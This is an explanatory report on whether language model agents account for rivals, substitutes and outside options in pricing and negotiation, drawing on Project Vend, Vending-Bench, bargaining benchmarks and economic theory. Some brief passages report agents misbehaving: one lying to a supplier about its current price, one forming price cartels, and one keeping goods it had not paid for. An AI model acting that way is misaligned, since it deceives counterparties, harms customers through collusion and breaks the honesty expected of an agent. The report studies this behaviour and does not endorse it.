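# Do language model agents take account of competitors and substitutes?

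## What counts as an alternative, and what it means for an agent to account for one

In 2025 an AI agent ran a small shop in the San Francisco office of Anthropic, which develops the Claude language models. The agent charged $3.00 for Coke Zero that staff could take free from a fridge next to the shop. It kept charging that price after a customer pointed this out, according to Anthropic's *Project Vend*.

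Anyone who sells, buys or negotiates has to consider what the other side could do instead, such as go to another seller, use something free, or walk away. Whether language model agents do this is an empirical question, and the answer varies a good deal with the model and the setting. It also depends on what "taking account" of an alternative means.

### What an agent can perceive

A language model takes in text and produces text. A language model agent is a program that runs one in a loop. The model reads the situation so far, calls a tool, reads the result, and repeats this until the task ends. In *Vending-Bench*, for example, Backlund and Petersson (2025) built an agent to run a simulated vending machine. It could read and write email, search the web, check its stock and bank balance, and instruct a second agent that filled the machine and set the prices. Each simulated morning, it received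 a notice of what had sold and whether it had new email.

An agent perceives a market only through its prompt (the instructions it starts with), the messages people send it, the output of its tools, and any notes it has kept. Unlike a human shopkeeper, who can see the bakery across the road, an agent learns of the bakery only if someone writes to it about the bakery or a search turns it up. The agent in Anthropic's office could search the web, send email, chat with customers, keep notes and change prices at the checkout, but none of these tools let it see the room. In *Project Vend*, the software developer Simon Willison quotes some of its instructions: it owned a vending machine, it should make a profit on popular products from wholesalers, and it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. The quoted lines don't mention where else the staff might find a drink.

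Notes matter because a model can read only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. In most of their runs, Backlund and Petersson gave their agent only the latest 30,000 tokens of its history (a token is a word or part of one). Once an email from a cheaper supplier fell outside that limit, the agent could use the price only if it had written it down and later looked it up.

### The vocabulary of alternatives

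Suppose a woman pins up a notice at work to sell her bicycle, and a colleague answers. The colleague is her *counterparty*, the person she is dealing with. An agent's counterparty may be a customer, a supplier or a negotiating partner. A dealer has already offered the woman $150. That offer is an *outside option*, something she can get if she doesn't sell to the colleague, and keeping the bicycle is another. Negotiation researchers call a party's best outside option its BATNA, for "best alternative to a negotiated agreement". *PieArena* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2026), a set of negotiation tests adapted from business school courses, defines it as the payoff a party can secure if the talks fail.

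Her *reservation price* is the worst price at which she still prefers the deal to her outside option. Here it is roughly $150, perhaps a little more if haggling with a colleague is a nuisance. He can buy a similar bicycle from a shop for $220, so his reservation price is near $220. Any price between the two leaves both of them better off. If the dealer had offered $250, no price would benefit both of them, and she should sell to the dealer.

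A *substitute* is another product, paid or free, that meets the same want. For the colleague, this might be a bus pass or a bicycle borrowed from his sister. A *rival* is another seller or buyer competing for the same counterparties, such as the neighbour who pins up a notice for her own bicycle the next morning. Rivals can respond. The neighbour may cut her price when she sees the first notice change, but the price of a bus pass will stay the same. A substitute also need not come from a rival. Nobody makes money from a borrowed bicycle or a staff fridge, so an agent that looks for competition by searching for other sellers will miss them.

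*Situational modelling* is the agent's picture of who is around it, what they want and what else they could do, as shown in its choices. The bicycle seller does this well if she notices the neighbour's notice, guesses that her colleague has seen it too, and lowers her price before he asks. The definition refers to choices because a language model can write fluently about competition and then set a price as if there were none. *Competitor neglect* is the fault of deciding as if rivals or substitutes did not exist when facts about them are available to the agent.

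### Whose alternative it is, and whether anyone has stated it

An agent needs to know its own alternatives to decide when to walk away from a deal, and its counterparty's alternatives to judge how much it can demand. An agent that handles one of these well may not handle the other well.

Recent agents clearly understand that their own alternatives are useful in bargaining. Andon Labs, the evaluation company that set up the office shop with Anthropic, also runs a simulation in which an agent has $500, a vending machine and one year to make money. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) describes a run in which Claude Opus 5.5 paid its supplier $1.35 per soda and, thirteen steps later, told a competing supplier that it was paying $1.00, a discounted price it had requested but not received. The new supplier matched the $1.00 price. The claim was dishonest, and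 it is hard to explain unless the agent understood that a supplier offers better terms to a buyer who can go elsewhere. The run doesn't show whether the same agent considers where else its customers can buy.

Having no alternative is also information worth hiding. *SovereignNegotiation-Bench* (2026), a test of agents that bargain on a person's behalf, uses a simulated counterparty that exploits every slip. If the agent reveals its reservation price, the counterparty offers exactly that and holds firm. If the agent reveals that it has no alternative, the counterparty gives up at most half of the gain available above the agent's original limit. This counterparty is deliberately harsher than actual language model counterparties, which often fail to exploit a limit they know.

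The other distinction is between alternatives that the prompt states and alternatives that the agent must discover or infer. *TERMS-Bench* (2026), which tests haggling over a single price, gives the agent its own reservation price as a fixed limit, but the agent has to infer what sort of counterparty it faces from the prices and messages it sees. In Zhu and colleagues' scenarios, each side knows its own BATNA but not the other's. Discovering an alternative takes more initiative. In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, the current version of the vending simulation, some suppliers quote unreasonable prices or switch the goods after a deal, and reliable ones can go out of business. The agent isn't sent a list of replacements, so it has to suspect that a better supplier exists and search for one.

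Good results with stated limits are therefore only modest evidence that a model takes account of alternatives. When Zhu and colleagues had 13 models negotiate against each other, most respected their own BATNA at or near 100% of the time, and the lowest rate was 95%, for ERNIE-4.5. But the prompt gave the limit as a number, so someone else had already found and valued the alternatives. A model can obey that number without knowing what the alternatives are.

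### Four steps from a fact to a decision

To account for an alternative, an agent must complete four steps:

1. Learn that the alternative exists.
2. Keep it in view until the moment of decision.
3. Work out what it does to the counterparty's choice.
4. Change its own action accordingly.

A failure at any point leads to much the same result, a price or an offer that doesn't account for the alternative. Each kind of failure therefore needs a different observation to identify it.

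An agent has failed to *learn* of an alternative when the alternative never appears in the log of its run, even though a search or a question would have revealed it. An investigator would check whether a shop agent ever looked up nearby prices or asked a customer where else people buy drinks. An agent that had no way of finding out has not neglected anything. An agent that is told of an alternative has learned of it, so the customer's remark about the fridge rules out ignorance as the reason the price didn't change.

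When an agent fails to *keep the alternative in view*, it makes a decision that contradicts something it read or wrote earlier. *SovereignNegotiation-Bench* tests for this directly. In 30% of its situations, the person the agent represents tightens the limit at the third turn, and a deal that satisfies only the old limit counts as a breach. Lapses can be cruder in long runs. Backlund and Petersson found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best model in their early-2025 tests, wrote itself a long summary every day and never retrieved one. They found no clear link between an agent's breakdowns and the point at which its context window filled up, so more memory would not obviously have prevented such lapses.

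An agent that cannot *work out the effect* will mention the alternative but wrongly predict the response to it. Andon Labs runs a competitive version of its simulation, the Arena, in which several agents run vending machines at the same location and customers almost always pick the cheapest option. *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* reports that in May 2026 Claude Opus 4.8 priced its Coke there well above its competitors and refused to lower the price even when sales stopped, referring to "premium positioning" in its reasoning. The agent presumably knew that others charged less, since it wrote about a premium, but it misjudged how customers would respond.

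The break before *action* looks the strangest, because the agent describes the other side correctly but gains nothing from it. *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues, 2026) had pairs of agents negotiate the sale of a car over ten terms, including price, delivery, colour and warranty. In some trials, one side received a ranked summary of the other side's priorities. The reasoning that the models wrote before each offer showed that informed agents identified these priorities early and accurately. Yet informing the seller lowered the seller's average score from 0.446 to 0.402 and raised the buyer's from 0.650 to 0.719, on a scale where 0 is the walk-away point and 1 is the ideal deal. Sellers used what they knew to please the buyer and asked for little in return. The study covered preferences, not outside options, and its two models, Qwen3-235B and DeepSeek-R1,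 date from 2025. It shows that a language model agent can understand the other side's priorities without using them to its own advantage, so newer agents are worth testing for the same problem.

The right change of action depends on the case, and it is not always a lower price. A shopkeeper next to a fridge that offers a drink for free might do best to stop stocking that drink. A seller with rivals can undercut them or try to persuade them all to charge more. Andon Labs reports that Claude Opus 5 proposed or joined price cartels in all six of its Arena games, and an agent that starts a cartel has certainly noticed its competitors.

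For this reason, a single price, high or low, is weak evidence of whether an agent accounted for an alternative. A better check on all four steps together is to run the same episode with and without the alternative and see whether the agent acts differently. *SovereignNegotiation-Bench* uses this method for a related purpose. It replays a negotiation with and without the sentence in which the agent gave something away, and takes the difference in the final price as the cost of the slip. This cost is exact for a simple rule-based agent, but language models vary from run to run, so for them the comparison gives only an estimate and needs many pairs of runs.

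### Why profit proves little

An agent's bank balance doesn't show whether it takes account of competitors when it has none. In the ordinary version of Vending-Bench 2, the agent runs its machine alone, and sales depend on such things as the weekday, the season, the weather and the price. Customers buy less when a price is too high, but in the original version another language model set each product's reference price once, and no competitor could lower it. GPT-6 Astra leads the Vending-Bench 2 table with an average of about $15,500. Andon Labs attributes the success of the top models to steady tool use throughout the year and to cheap stock, which they get by haggling persistently or finding better suppliers. This partly involves the agent's own alternatives among suppliers, but it doesn't require the agent to consider where else customers might go. Profit can also come from misconduct, as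 when GPT-6 Sol, which averaged $14,428, kept goods it had never paid for.

Losses are no easier to interpret. In its shortest run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet treated its orders as delivered before they had arrived, could not stock the machine, and eventually declared the business closed. Anthropic's shop lost the most money on metal cubes that it priced below cost. Claude Opus 4.8 overpriced its Coke, but it also sent about thirty times as much money to fraudulent wholesalers as its predecessor Opus 4.7, accepted supplier prices around twice as high, and often left its machine mostly empty. Its final balance doesn't show how much money each of these mistakes lost. The same problem affects Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, in which agents invent businesses and sell to the real public. In early December 2026, all fifteen businesses on its page were losing money and ten had yet to make a sale.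 A website may have no customers because its rivals are better or because nobody has found it.

### What each kind of evidence can show

Economic theory provides the benchmark, which is the price or deal that a party would choose if it accounted correctly for the alternative. Bargaining experiments can show whether a deal changes when the experimenter improves one side's outside option and changes nothing else. Pricing experiments with one or a few rivals show how an agent responds to competitors' prices that it can see, and whether it undercuts them or settles into high prices alongside them. Simulated markets with many buyers and sellers also test whether agents find the better offer when there are more offers than they can easily compare. A simulated business that lasts a year tests whether an agent keeps track of a rival across 3,000 to 6,000 messages, most of them about something else.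 Real shops and online businesses expose agents to alternatives that no experimenter planned, but with little control over other conditions. Written tests and records of an agent's reasoning come closest to showing which step went wrong, provided that what the agent wrote at least partly influenced what it did.

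## How alternatives should change a price or a deal in economic theory

### A free substitute nearby

Suppose a visitor to an office shop values a cold can of cola at $3.00, and the shop pays $0.75 for it wholesale (these figures are invented). A fridge down the corridor has the same cola for free, and the visitor would pay $0.20 to avoid the walk. The visitor gains $2.80 by taking the free can and $3.00 minus the price by buying from the shop, so the shop makes a sale only if it charges $0.20 or less. At that price it loses at least $0.55 on each can, so it would do better to stop selling cola.

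The visitor's $3.00 valuation doesn't affect this limit, because the free can is just as good. A customer will pay at most the extra value of the shop's product over the substitute, plus the trouble of getting the substitute. The shop can therefore still make money on a drink that the fridge lacks. If the visitor values a cherry cola at $4.00, they will pay up to $1.20 for it, since the free can is worth $2.80 to them after the trouble of getting it. At the same wholesale cost, the shop earns up to $0.45.

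Now suppose the fridge is empty one time in ten, and visitors know when it is. A price of $3.00 earns $2.25 from each visitor who finds the fridge empty and nothing from the rest, or about $0.23 per visitor overall. That is the best price for cola, so an agent that charges $3.00 next to a free fridge may have reasoned correctly about the price. But if a snack in the same place would earn $0.30 per visitor, the shop should stock the snack instead. An experimenter could test the agent's reasoning by telling it that someone now refills the fridge every hour. An agent that had been counting on the fridge being empty sometimes should then stop ordering cola.

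### Rival sellers

A second shop, unlike a fridge, might respond to the first shop's prices. If two shops sell identical products and every buyer takes the cheaper one, each shop gains by slightly undercutting the other until the price reaches cost. *Exploring Competitive and Collusive Behaviors in Algorithmic Pricing with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives cost as the only competitive price in this case. Andon Labs' Arena comes close to this case because its customers are price-driven.

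Most products differ enough that a seller can charge a few cents more than its rival and keep some of its customers. Economists often describe such markets with the *logit* demand model. Each product has a quality a and a price p, and buyers can also choose an "outside good", which usually means buying nothing. With two sellers of equal quality, and a value of zero for buying nothing, seller 1's share of customers is

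s₁ = e^((a − p₁)/m) ÷ [e^((a − p₁)/m) + e^((a − p₂)/m) + 1].

The 1 at the end represents the customers who buy nothing. The larger m is, the less buyers respond to price. A seller that charges $0.10 more than an equally good rival sells about two thirds as much as the rival when m is 0.25, and about a seventh as much when m is 0.05.

The best price balances two effects. Raising the price by a cent earns one more cent from each remaining customer, but it drives some customers away, and the seller loses its whole margin on each of them. In the logit model these effects cancel when

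p − c = m/(1 − s),

where c is the cost of one unit and s is the seller's share. A seller with a small share should add little more than m to its cost. A seller with a large share can add more, because fewer of its customers have somewhere attractive to go.

*Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) used this model to test whether pricing algorithms learn to collude. Its settings of two sellers, quality 2, cost 1 and m = 0.25 have become standard. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (Frick, 2026) calls the two-seller version the "workhorse environment" of this research. *Algorithmic Collusion at Test Time* (2026) uses logit demand to compare language models with older pricing algorithms.

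If the units are dollars, these values give a competitive price of about $1.47. Each seller then has 47% of customers, and the other 6% buy nothing. This fits the rule, which gives a markup of 0.25/0.53, or about $0.47. The joint-profit price comes from applying the rule to the two sellers as if they were one firm, using their combined share. At $1.92 they serve 73% of customers between them, and the markup is 0.25/0.27, or about $0.92. Each seller's profit per customer in the market rises from $0.223 at the competitive price to $0.337 at the joint-profit price.

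The higher price is hard to sustain. If one seller stays at $1.92, the other can cut its price to $1.66 and earn 0.412, which is 22% more than it earned by cooperating. Collusion therefore needs something to deter price cuts, usually the expectation that the rival will retaliate.

### What it costs to ignore a rival

A seller that ignores its rival assumes that customers choose only between its product and buying nothing. Under the pricing rule, it charges $1.80 and expects to serve 69% of customers. If the rival charges $1.47, the seller serves only 19% and earns 0.155. That is about 31% less than the 0.223 it would have earned by also charging $1.47, its best reply.

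The loss depends on what the rival does next, as these calculations show:

| Situation | Seller's price | Rival's price | Seller's share | Seller's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both charge the competitive price | 1.47 | 1.47 | 47% | 0.223 |
| Seller ignores rival, rival stays put | 1.80 | 1.47 | 19% | 0.155 |
| Seller ignores rival, rival adjusts | 1.80 | 1.61 | 28% | 0.225 |
| Both ignore each other | 1.80 | 1.80 | 41% | 0.327 |
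| Both charge the joint-profit price | 1.92 | 1.92 | 36% | 0.337 |

A rival that notices the $1.80 price earns the most by raising its own to $1.61. This sends enough customers back to the first seller that it loses no profit from its mistake. If both sellers make the mistake, both earn high profits.

Sellers can score high on a measure of collusion without considering each other. Calvano and colleagues score a market by its profit gain, which is 0% when sellers earn the competitive profit and 100% when they earn the joint-profit maximum. Without communicating, their algorithms learned by trial and error which price to charge after each pair of previous prices, and their profit gains ranged from 70% to 90%. Two sellers that had never considered each other would score about 91%.

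Sellers can therefore get a high score by responding to each other in sophisticated ways or by ignoring each other entirely. Calvano and colleagues mention earlier work on "collusion by mistake", in which programs leave competitors out of their demand estimates and so underestimate how strongly customers respond to price. To rule this out, they examined how the algorithms responded when one of them cut its price. The rival punished the cut for a while, and then both gradually returned to high prices. The profit gain also fell from over 80% to 16% when the algorithms gave much less weight to future profits, as one would expect if the threat of punishment had kept prices up. Frick applied a similar test to a newer kind of algorithm. In 36% of simulations, the punishment was strong enough to make a one-period price cut unprofitable.

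*Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) uses the word less strictly. It acknowledges the difference between high prices and collusion, but uses "algorithmic collusion" for any prices above the competitive level, so the two oblivious sellers would count as colluding.

### When customers can buy nothing

Customers' option to buy nothing greatly limits what colluding sellers can charge but barely lowers the competitive price. If every customer had to buy from one of the two sellers, each seller would have half the market and the competitive price would rise only from $1.47 to $1.50. The joint-profit price would have no upper limit, as *Domination-Avoiding Learning Agents Cannot Collude* (2026) points out, because customers would pay whatever the sellers jointly demanded.

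A free substitute has the opposite effect. Suppose a free product of half the quality appears, which raises the value of not buying from 0 to 1. The competitive price falls to $1.31 and the joint-profit price to $1.37, so sellers would gain little from colluding. A seller in this model always adds at least m to its cost, even when the free alternative is excellent, because the model assumes that tastes vary and a few customers will always prefer its product. The office shop example had no such customers for ordinary cola because it gave every visitor the same tastes. An agent in a real office would have to find out which assumption is closer to the truth.

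### Cost-plus pricing

A seller can set a price without considering the buyer's alternatives by adding a fixed percentage to its cost, which is called cost-plus pricing. A shop that doubles its wholesale cost would charge $1.50 for the cola whether or not there was a fridge. With no fridge, the shop gives up half of the $3.00 the visitor would have paid. If there is a fridge and it is always full, the shop sells nothing. If the fridge is empty one time in ten, the shop earns $0.075 per visitor, a third of what it could earn.

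A fixed markup over cost keeps a shop from selling below cost, which Anthropic's office agent did with its metal cubes. Cost determines the lowest price worth accepting, but the highest price a customer will pay depends on the customer's alternatives, which a fixed markup ignores.

A fixed markup can give the right price until the market changes. In the two-seller market, adding 47% to cost gives exactly the competitive price, $1.47. If the rival closes down, the best price rises to $1.80, and a seller that stays at $1.47 earns 24% less than it could. If the rival instead cuts its price to $1.30, the best reply is about $1.40, but staying at $1.47 reduces profit by only 2%. Because moderate mistakes near the best price reduce profit so little, an agent's next price is better evidence than its profit of whether it has noticed a rival's price cut.

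### Splitting the gains in a negotiation

Sellers in these models post a price, and customers accept or reject it. When two parties haggle, their reservation prices only set the limits, and we need a theory of bargaining to predict where between them the price will fall.

Suppose a seller has a good that cost 40, and a buyer values it at 100. The seller has no other buyer, but the buyer can buy the same good elsewhere at a fixed price of 60 or 80. That price becomes the buyer's reservation price. Two well-known bargaining solutions predict different prices for this deal.

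In *The Bargaining Problem*, Nash (1950) assumed that two rational people would not settle for a deal if another were better for both of them. He also assumed that they would gain equally if their positions were symmetrical, and that removing deals they had not chosen would not change their choice. Under these assumptions, they choose the deal that maximises the product of their gains, measured from what each would get without an agreement. When they bargain over money and value each dollar equally, they gain equally.

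If the good costs 60 elsewhere and the buyer will go there if talks fail, a deal at price p gives the seller a gain of p − 40 and the buyer a gain of 60 − p. The product of these gains is largest at a price of 50, where each side gains 10. If the good costs 80 elsewhere, the same calculation gives a price of 60.

The other solution comes from modelling the haggling itself. *Noncooperative Models of Bargaining* (Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein, 1989) describes a game in which the parties take turns to make offers, and each refusal delays the deal. The total gain from trade is 100 − 40 = 60. Suppose each round of delay multiplies the value of a deal by d, a number slightly below 1, and let V be the gain of whoever is making an offer. The other party can refuse and make the next offer, which is worth dV to it today, so the party making the offer has to give it dV. Hence V = 60 − dV, and V =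 60/(1 + d). With d = 0.9, the first party to make an offer gains about 31.6 and the other about 28.4. As d approaches 1 and delay matters less, both gains approach 30 and the price approaches 70.

Suppose the buyer can now leave after refusing an offer. If the good costs 80 elsewhere, leaving gives the buyer a gain of 20, while staying gives about 30. The threat to leave isn't credible, so the seller can ignore it and the price stays at 70. If the good costs 60 elsewhere, leaving gives 40, which is more than staying does. The seller has to match the price of 60 but needn't go lower. Under this *outside-option principle*, an outside option affects a deal only if it is better than what the party would get by continuing to bargain, in which case the party gets exactly the value of the option.

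| Price elsewhere | Nash's solution, with the outside option as the fallback | Outside-option principle |
|---|---|---|
| No other seller | 70 | 70 |
| 90 | 65 | 70 |
| 80 | 60 | 70 |
| 70 | 55 | 70 |
| 60 | 50 | 60 |
| 50 | 45 | 50 |

### Why the two solutions differ

The solutions disagree because they make different assumptions about what happens when the parties fail to agree. Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein distinguish between a party choosing to leave, an outside event ending the talks, and the talks continuing without a deal. *The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling* (Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky, 1986) compares two reasons bargainers might want to settle, which are impatience and the risk that the talks break down. Both models lead to Nash's solution when the pressure to settle is very small, but the fallback to use in that solution depends on which reason applies.

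Suppose the buyer worries that someone else could withdraw the good at any moment, leaving the buyer to pay 80 elsewhere. The buyer can't prevent this by staying, so the risk affects the bargaining from the start. Nash's solution with the outside option as the fallback then applies and gives a price of 60. If the only pressure is the cost of delay and the buyer is free to leave or stay, the outside-option principle applies and gives a price of 70.

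Small changes to the rules can matter even more. If talks end after a fixed number of turns and neither side loses anything by waiting, whoever makes the last offer can in theory take the whole gain. When the good is on sale elsewhere at 80, the price would be about 80 if the seller makes the last offer and about 40 if the buyer does. Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein also report that several outcomes become possible if a party can leave right after the other side refuses its offer, as when a caller names a final price and can hang up if it is refused. Anyone who scores agents against a rational price therefore needs to derive that price from the benchmark's own rules.

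Whether a test can tell the two solutions apart also depends on the outside options it uses. When the price elsewhere falls from 80 to 60, both solutions predict that the deal will become 10 cheaper, so the size of the change can't distinguish them. A fall from 90 to 80 can, because Nash's solution predicts a drop of 5 and the outside-option principle predicts no change. An agent that always proposes the midpoint between cost and value, here 70, would match the outside-option principle in the first four rows of the table even though it ignores the outside option. Its proposals would differ from the principle's predictions only in the last two rows.

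### What human bargainers do

People often fall short of both solutions, partly because they like equal splits. In *How fully do people exploit their bargaining position?*, Anbarci and Feltovich (2017) had pairs of people divide a sum of money, and each person received a fallback payment if they failed to agree. Participants earned their fallbacks in a repetitive task, and both knew all the amounts. Nash's solution is a suitable benchmark because a participant could not leave early for the fallback. It predicts that each extra dollar of a person's fallback adds 50 cents to their share of the deal.

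Participants generally gained less than this. They responded least when each made a single demand without seeing the other's, and more when they could exchange proposals freely. They came close to the prediction only when they could exchange proposals and one person's fallback was more than half the total, so an equal split would have cost that person money.

Binmore, Shaked and Sutton tested the two solutions in a 1989 experiment, and the outside-option principle predicted the deals better. Dufwenberg, Servátka and Vadovič (2016), in *Honesty and Informal Agreements*, found a similar result when students divided $30 by alternating offers. In one version, agreements were binding, one student had a fallback of $10 and the other had nothing. Splitting the gain above the fallbacks equally would give the student with the fallback $20, while the outside-option principle gives $15, because $10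 is less than half of the $30. Of 24 pairs, 22 agreed on $15 each. This supports the principle only weakly, since people who split everything equally out of habit would also have agreed on $15.

In *A General Experiment on Bargaining in Demand Games with Outside Options*, Kahn and Murnighan (1993) varied the outside option, the cost of delay, the risk that talks would end and who moved first. The results largely contradicted the theory's exact predictions, and players without an outside option demanded more than the theory allowed. But behaviour tended to differ between conditions in the predicted direction. It is reasonable to test language model agents the same way, checking the direction of their response before its exact size. An agent that proposes an equal split despite a strong outside option is making a mistake that people also make.

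### What an agent would need to know

These benchmarks assume more information than most agents have. Nash assumed that each bargainer fully knows the other's preferences. When valuations are private, even rational bargainers will miss some deals that would benefit both of them. Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein describe a case in which the seller's cost and the buyer's value are each equally likely to be anywhere in a range, say 0 to 100. Both submit a sealed price, and if the buyer's is higher, they trade halfway between the two. In one equilibrium, a seller with a cost of 40 asks for about 52 to avoid selling at too low a price, and a buyer with a value of 60 offers about 48 to avoid paying too much. They don't trade, although any price between 40 and 60 would have suited both.

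In this equilibrium, trade happens only when the buyer's value exceeds the seller's cost by at least 25. About 44% of the pairs that could gain from trading fail to trade, but these pairs have the least to gain, so only 16% of the total possible gain is lost. No other procedure does better on average under these conditions if the parties act in their own interest and are free to decline. An agent that fails to close a profitable deal therefore may not have misjudged its counterparty.

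Sellers in the pricing model need to see their rivals' prices. Calvano and colleagues assume they can, which is reasonable for many online marketplaces. Amazon, for example, lets sellers look up the current and past prices of any product. The agent in Anthropic's office had no such service for the fridge. Prices alone also don't show how strongly customers respond to them, so a seller that doesn't know m has to estimate it from its own sales.

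Learning this by trial and error can be very slow. In a typical setting, Calvano and colleagues' algorithms took about 850,000 periods to settle on a strategy, and Frick's newer algorithms can settle within 50,000. At one price a day, 50,000 periods would take 137 years. An agent that runs a simulated shop for one year therefore has to rely mostly on what it already knows about customers and competitors and what it can find out by asking.

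## Bargaining experiments in which one side can deal elsewhere

Few published experiments have a language model agent negotiate the same sale repeatedly while changing only what one side could get elsewhere. In most bargaining experiments, both sides get nothing if the talks fail. *TERMS-Bench* and *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026), a study of honesty between buyers and sellers, both use this rule. Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, chose it so that threats to walk away would not affect their results. *Computing Perfect Bayesian Equilibria, with Application to Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis* (2026) describes a game in which each player privately holds an outside offer of random size and may signal whether it is high or low. The game doesn't use natural language, so it isn't evidence about language models.

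Earlier benchmarks focused on other questions. Zhu and colleagues trace them from recorded dialogues in 2017, through negotiations over several issues in 2021, to tests of four to six chatbots in 2024. According to *TERMS-Bench*, such tests usually score agents by how often they close a deal or how much of the gain they capture. An agent can score well on both without considering what the other side could do instead of making the deal.

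*PieArena*, from February 2026, does give both sides outside options with a definite value. A party's surplus is the value of the deal to that party minus the value of its best alternative (its BATNA), and the two surpluses add up to the "pie". Suppose the bicycle seller from the first section, who can get $150 from a dealer, sells to her colleague for $180. Her surplus is $30. He would otherwise pay $220 in a shop, so his surplus is $40, or 57% of the $70 pie. If the dealer had offered $180, the same sale would have given her no surplus.

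The benchmark has six scenarios. Two are negotiations over a single price, one for a contractor's job and the other for a small property. Two are job offers with several terms, and one is a patent-style licence with a bonus due only if a regulator approves the invention. The sixth is a site purchase in which no deal is possible, because the buyer insists on using the site freely and the seller insists on preserving its current use. Each side's private BATNA stays the same from run to run, so the benchmark can test whether agents respect their outside options but not whether prices change when those options change.

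### Whether the price moves

*LLM Rationalis?* (Shah, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) came closest to varying the outside option. Its agents negotiated the sale of a house with an asking price of $240,000. The seller could not accept less than $225,000, the buyer could not pay more than $235,000, and neither knew the other's limit. The researchers rewrote the prompts to make one side strong or weak. A strong buyer was an investor in no hurry, with several similar houses to choose from. A weak buyer had young children, a wife pressing him to move and no other house in view. A strong seller had another seriously interested buyer, and a weak seller needed to sell in a recession. The models were small ones OpenAI released in 2024 and 2025, and each negotiated with a copy of itself.

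A buyer with other houses to choose from should pay less than a buyer with none, and a seller with another interested buyer should get more than one who is desperate to sell. These are the median prices, in thousands of dollars:

| Model | House details in the prompt | Strong buyer | Weak buyer | Strong seller | Weak seller |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | Yes | 230.0 | 233.8 | 232.5 | 232.5 |
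| GPT-4.1-mini | No | 225.0 | 225.0 | 225.0 | 225.0 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | Yes | 235.0 | 235.0 | 235.0 | 235.0 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | No | 231.0 | 235.0 | 232.5 | 232.5 |
| GPT-4o-mini | Yes | 225.0 | 225.0 | 225.0 | 225.0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | No | 227.5 | 225.0 | 225.0 | 225.0 |
| o4-mini | Yes | 235.0 | 233.8 | 226.3 | 235.0 |
| o4-mini | No | 225.0 | 225.0 | 225.0 | 225.0 |

In the sixteen comparisons between a strong and a weak party, the price moved in the expected direction in two, in the opposite direction in three, and stayed the same in eleven. The largest change was in the opposite direction, where o4-mini's weak sellers got $8,700 more than its strong ones.

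Shah and colleagues also examined how each side reached its final price. They fitted an S-shaped curve to its offers, y = d + b·tanh(ax − c), where x is the turn and y is the offer. The middle of the range of offers is d, half the width of that range is b, a is how quickly the agent moves across it, and c determines when the agent does so. Buyers played by o4-mini conceded fastest when they were strong, although a strong negotiator would normally concede slowly. GPT-4.1-nano was more rigid when strong, scoring 0.71 when strong and 0.54 when weak on an index that approaches 1 when an agent makes all its concessions in a short burst. Without the house details, the pattern reversed, with scores of 0.24 when strong and 0.74 when weak.

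This is only weak evidence about outside options. The prompts changed the time pressure along with the alternatives, and they kept the buyer's limit at $235,000 whether or not other houses were available. A reservation price should already reflect the outside option, so a model could defensibly rely on the number and ignore the story. The other houses had no exact prices, so we can't use theory to work out how far the deal price should have moved. The buyer prompts printed in the paper also give $225,000 as a target price, which is the seller's minimum. The paper treats opening offers of $225,000 as a failure to infer the room for bargaining, but the buyers may just have been following instructions.

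Liang and Xu measure more cleanly how strongly agents respond to bargaining power, although in their experiment the power comes from patience. A seller makes goods for $30 each, and a buyer resells them for $60. Both agents know from the prompt how much each side's profit shrinks with every round of delay. If the buyer's profit shrinks by 60% a round and the seller's by 10%, the buyer should get about 13% of the total gain in equilibrium. If the two rates are swapped, the buyer should get about 91%. Across nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba, buyers got 40% in the first case and 71% in the second. The buyer's share moved in the predicted direction, but by only about two fifths of the predicted amount.

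People show a similar pattern. Anbarci and Feltovich found that human bargainers usually respond too little to changes in their fallback payments. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026) summarises a study of over 25 million eBay negotiations, which found that more patient buyers get lower prices. Language model agents may well under-respond to outside options too, but these experiments don't measure that.

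The split also depended heavily on which company made the model. When models negotiated with copies of themselves, buyers averaged 40% of the gain with OpenAI's models, 50% with Google's and 70% with Alibaba's. Buyers running on Alibaba's Qwen3-Max got 91%. All the agents had the same information and outside options, so a favourable price may reflect a model's bargaining tendencies rather than its assessment of the other side's position.

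The same caution applies when agents do well against people. Zhu and colleagues had GPT-5, a model from August 2025, buy a small property from students who had just taken a negotiation course. In 68 sessions, GPT-5 captured an average of 60.3% of the $200,000 surplus. In 40 sessions of a job negotiation with several terms, the students got 53.8%, a lead that was not statistically significant. GPT-5 was clearly a capable negotiator, but because each side's best alternative to a deal never changed, we can't tell whether it would have paid more to a student with a better one.

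### Finding out about alternatives

An agent that hasn't been told about an alternative can ask. In the house negotiations, Shah and colleagues classified 30% of the human negotiators' strategies as active listening and probing, but less than 5% of any model's. The category covers all probing, not only questions about other offers, and a language model did the initial labelling, with moderate agreement from human reviewers. Still, the gap is large, and these small models seem to have asked few questions of any kind.

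An agent can also learn about the other side from its offers. In *TERMS-Bench*, published in May 2026, 13 models each played 1,800 negotiations against a simulated counterparty. After every round, they estimated its reservation price, urgency and bargaining aggressiveness. For all the frontier models tested, including Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, the combined error stayed flat or grew over ten rounds, even though each new offer provided more information. Most of the error came from judging aggressiveness, so the models estimated the reservation price better than the combined error suggests.

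*TERMS-Bench* also tested whether agents did better when given information about the counterparty. When Opus 4.7 received the counterparty's true reservation price, urgency and stance, it closed the whole gap between its usual performance and that of a computed best strategy. When it received only the correct probabilities of these values, it closed 1% of the gap. The much older GPT-4o-mini gained almost nothing even from the true values.

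A seller can also use an offer to learn what the buyer knows. In Liang and Xu's experiment, the buyer privately knew whether average demand was 80 units or 40, and the seller knew only that the two were equally likely. In equilibrium, a seller who goes first makes an offer that only a high-demand buyer will accept, so a refusal reveals that demand is low. The models' opening offers instead averaged 60.5 units, about halfway between the two cases.

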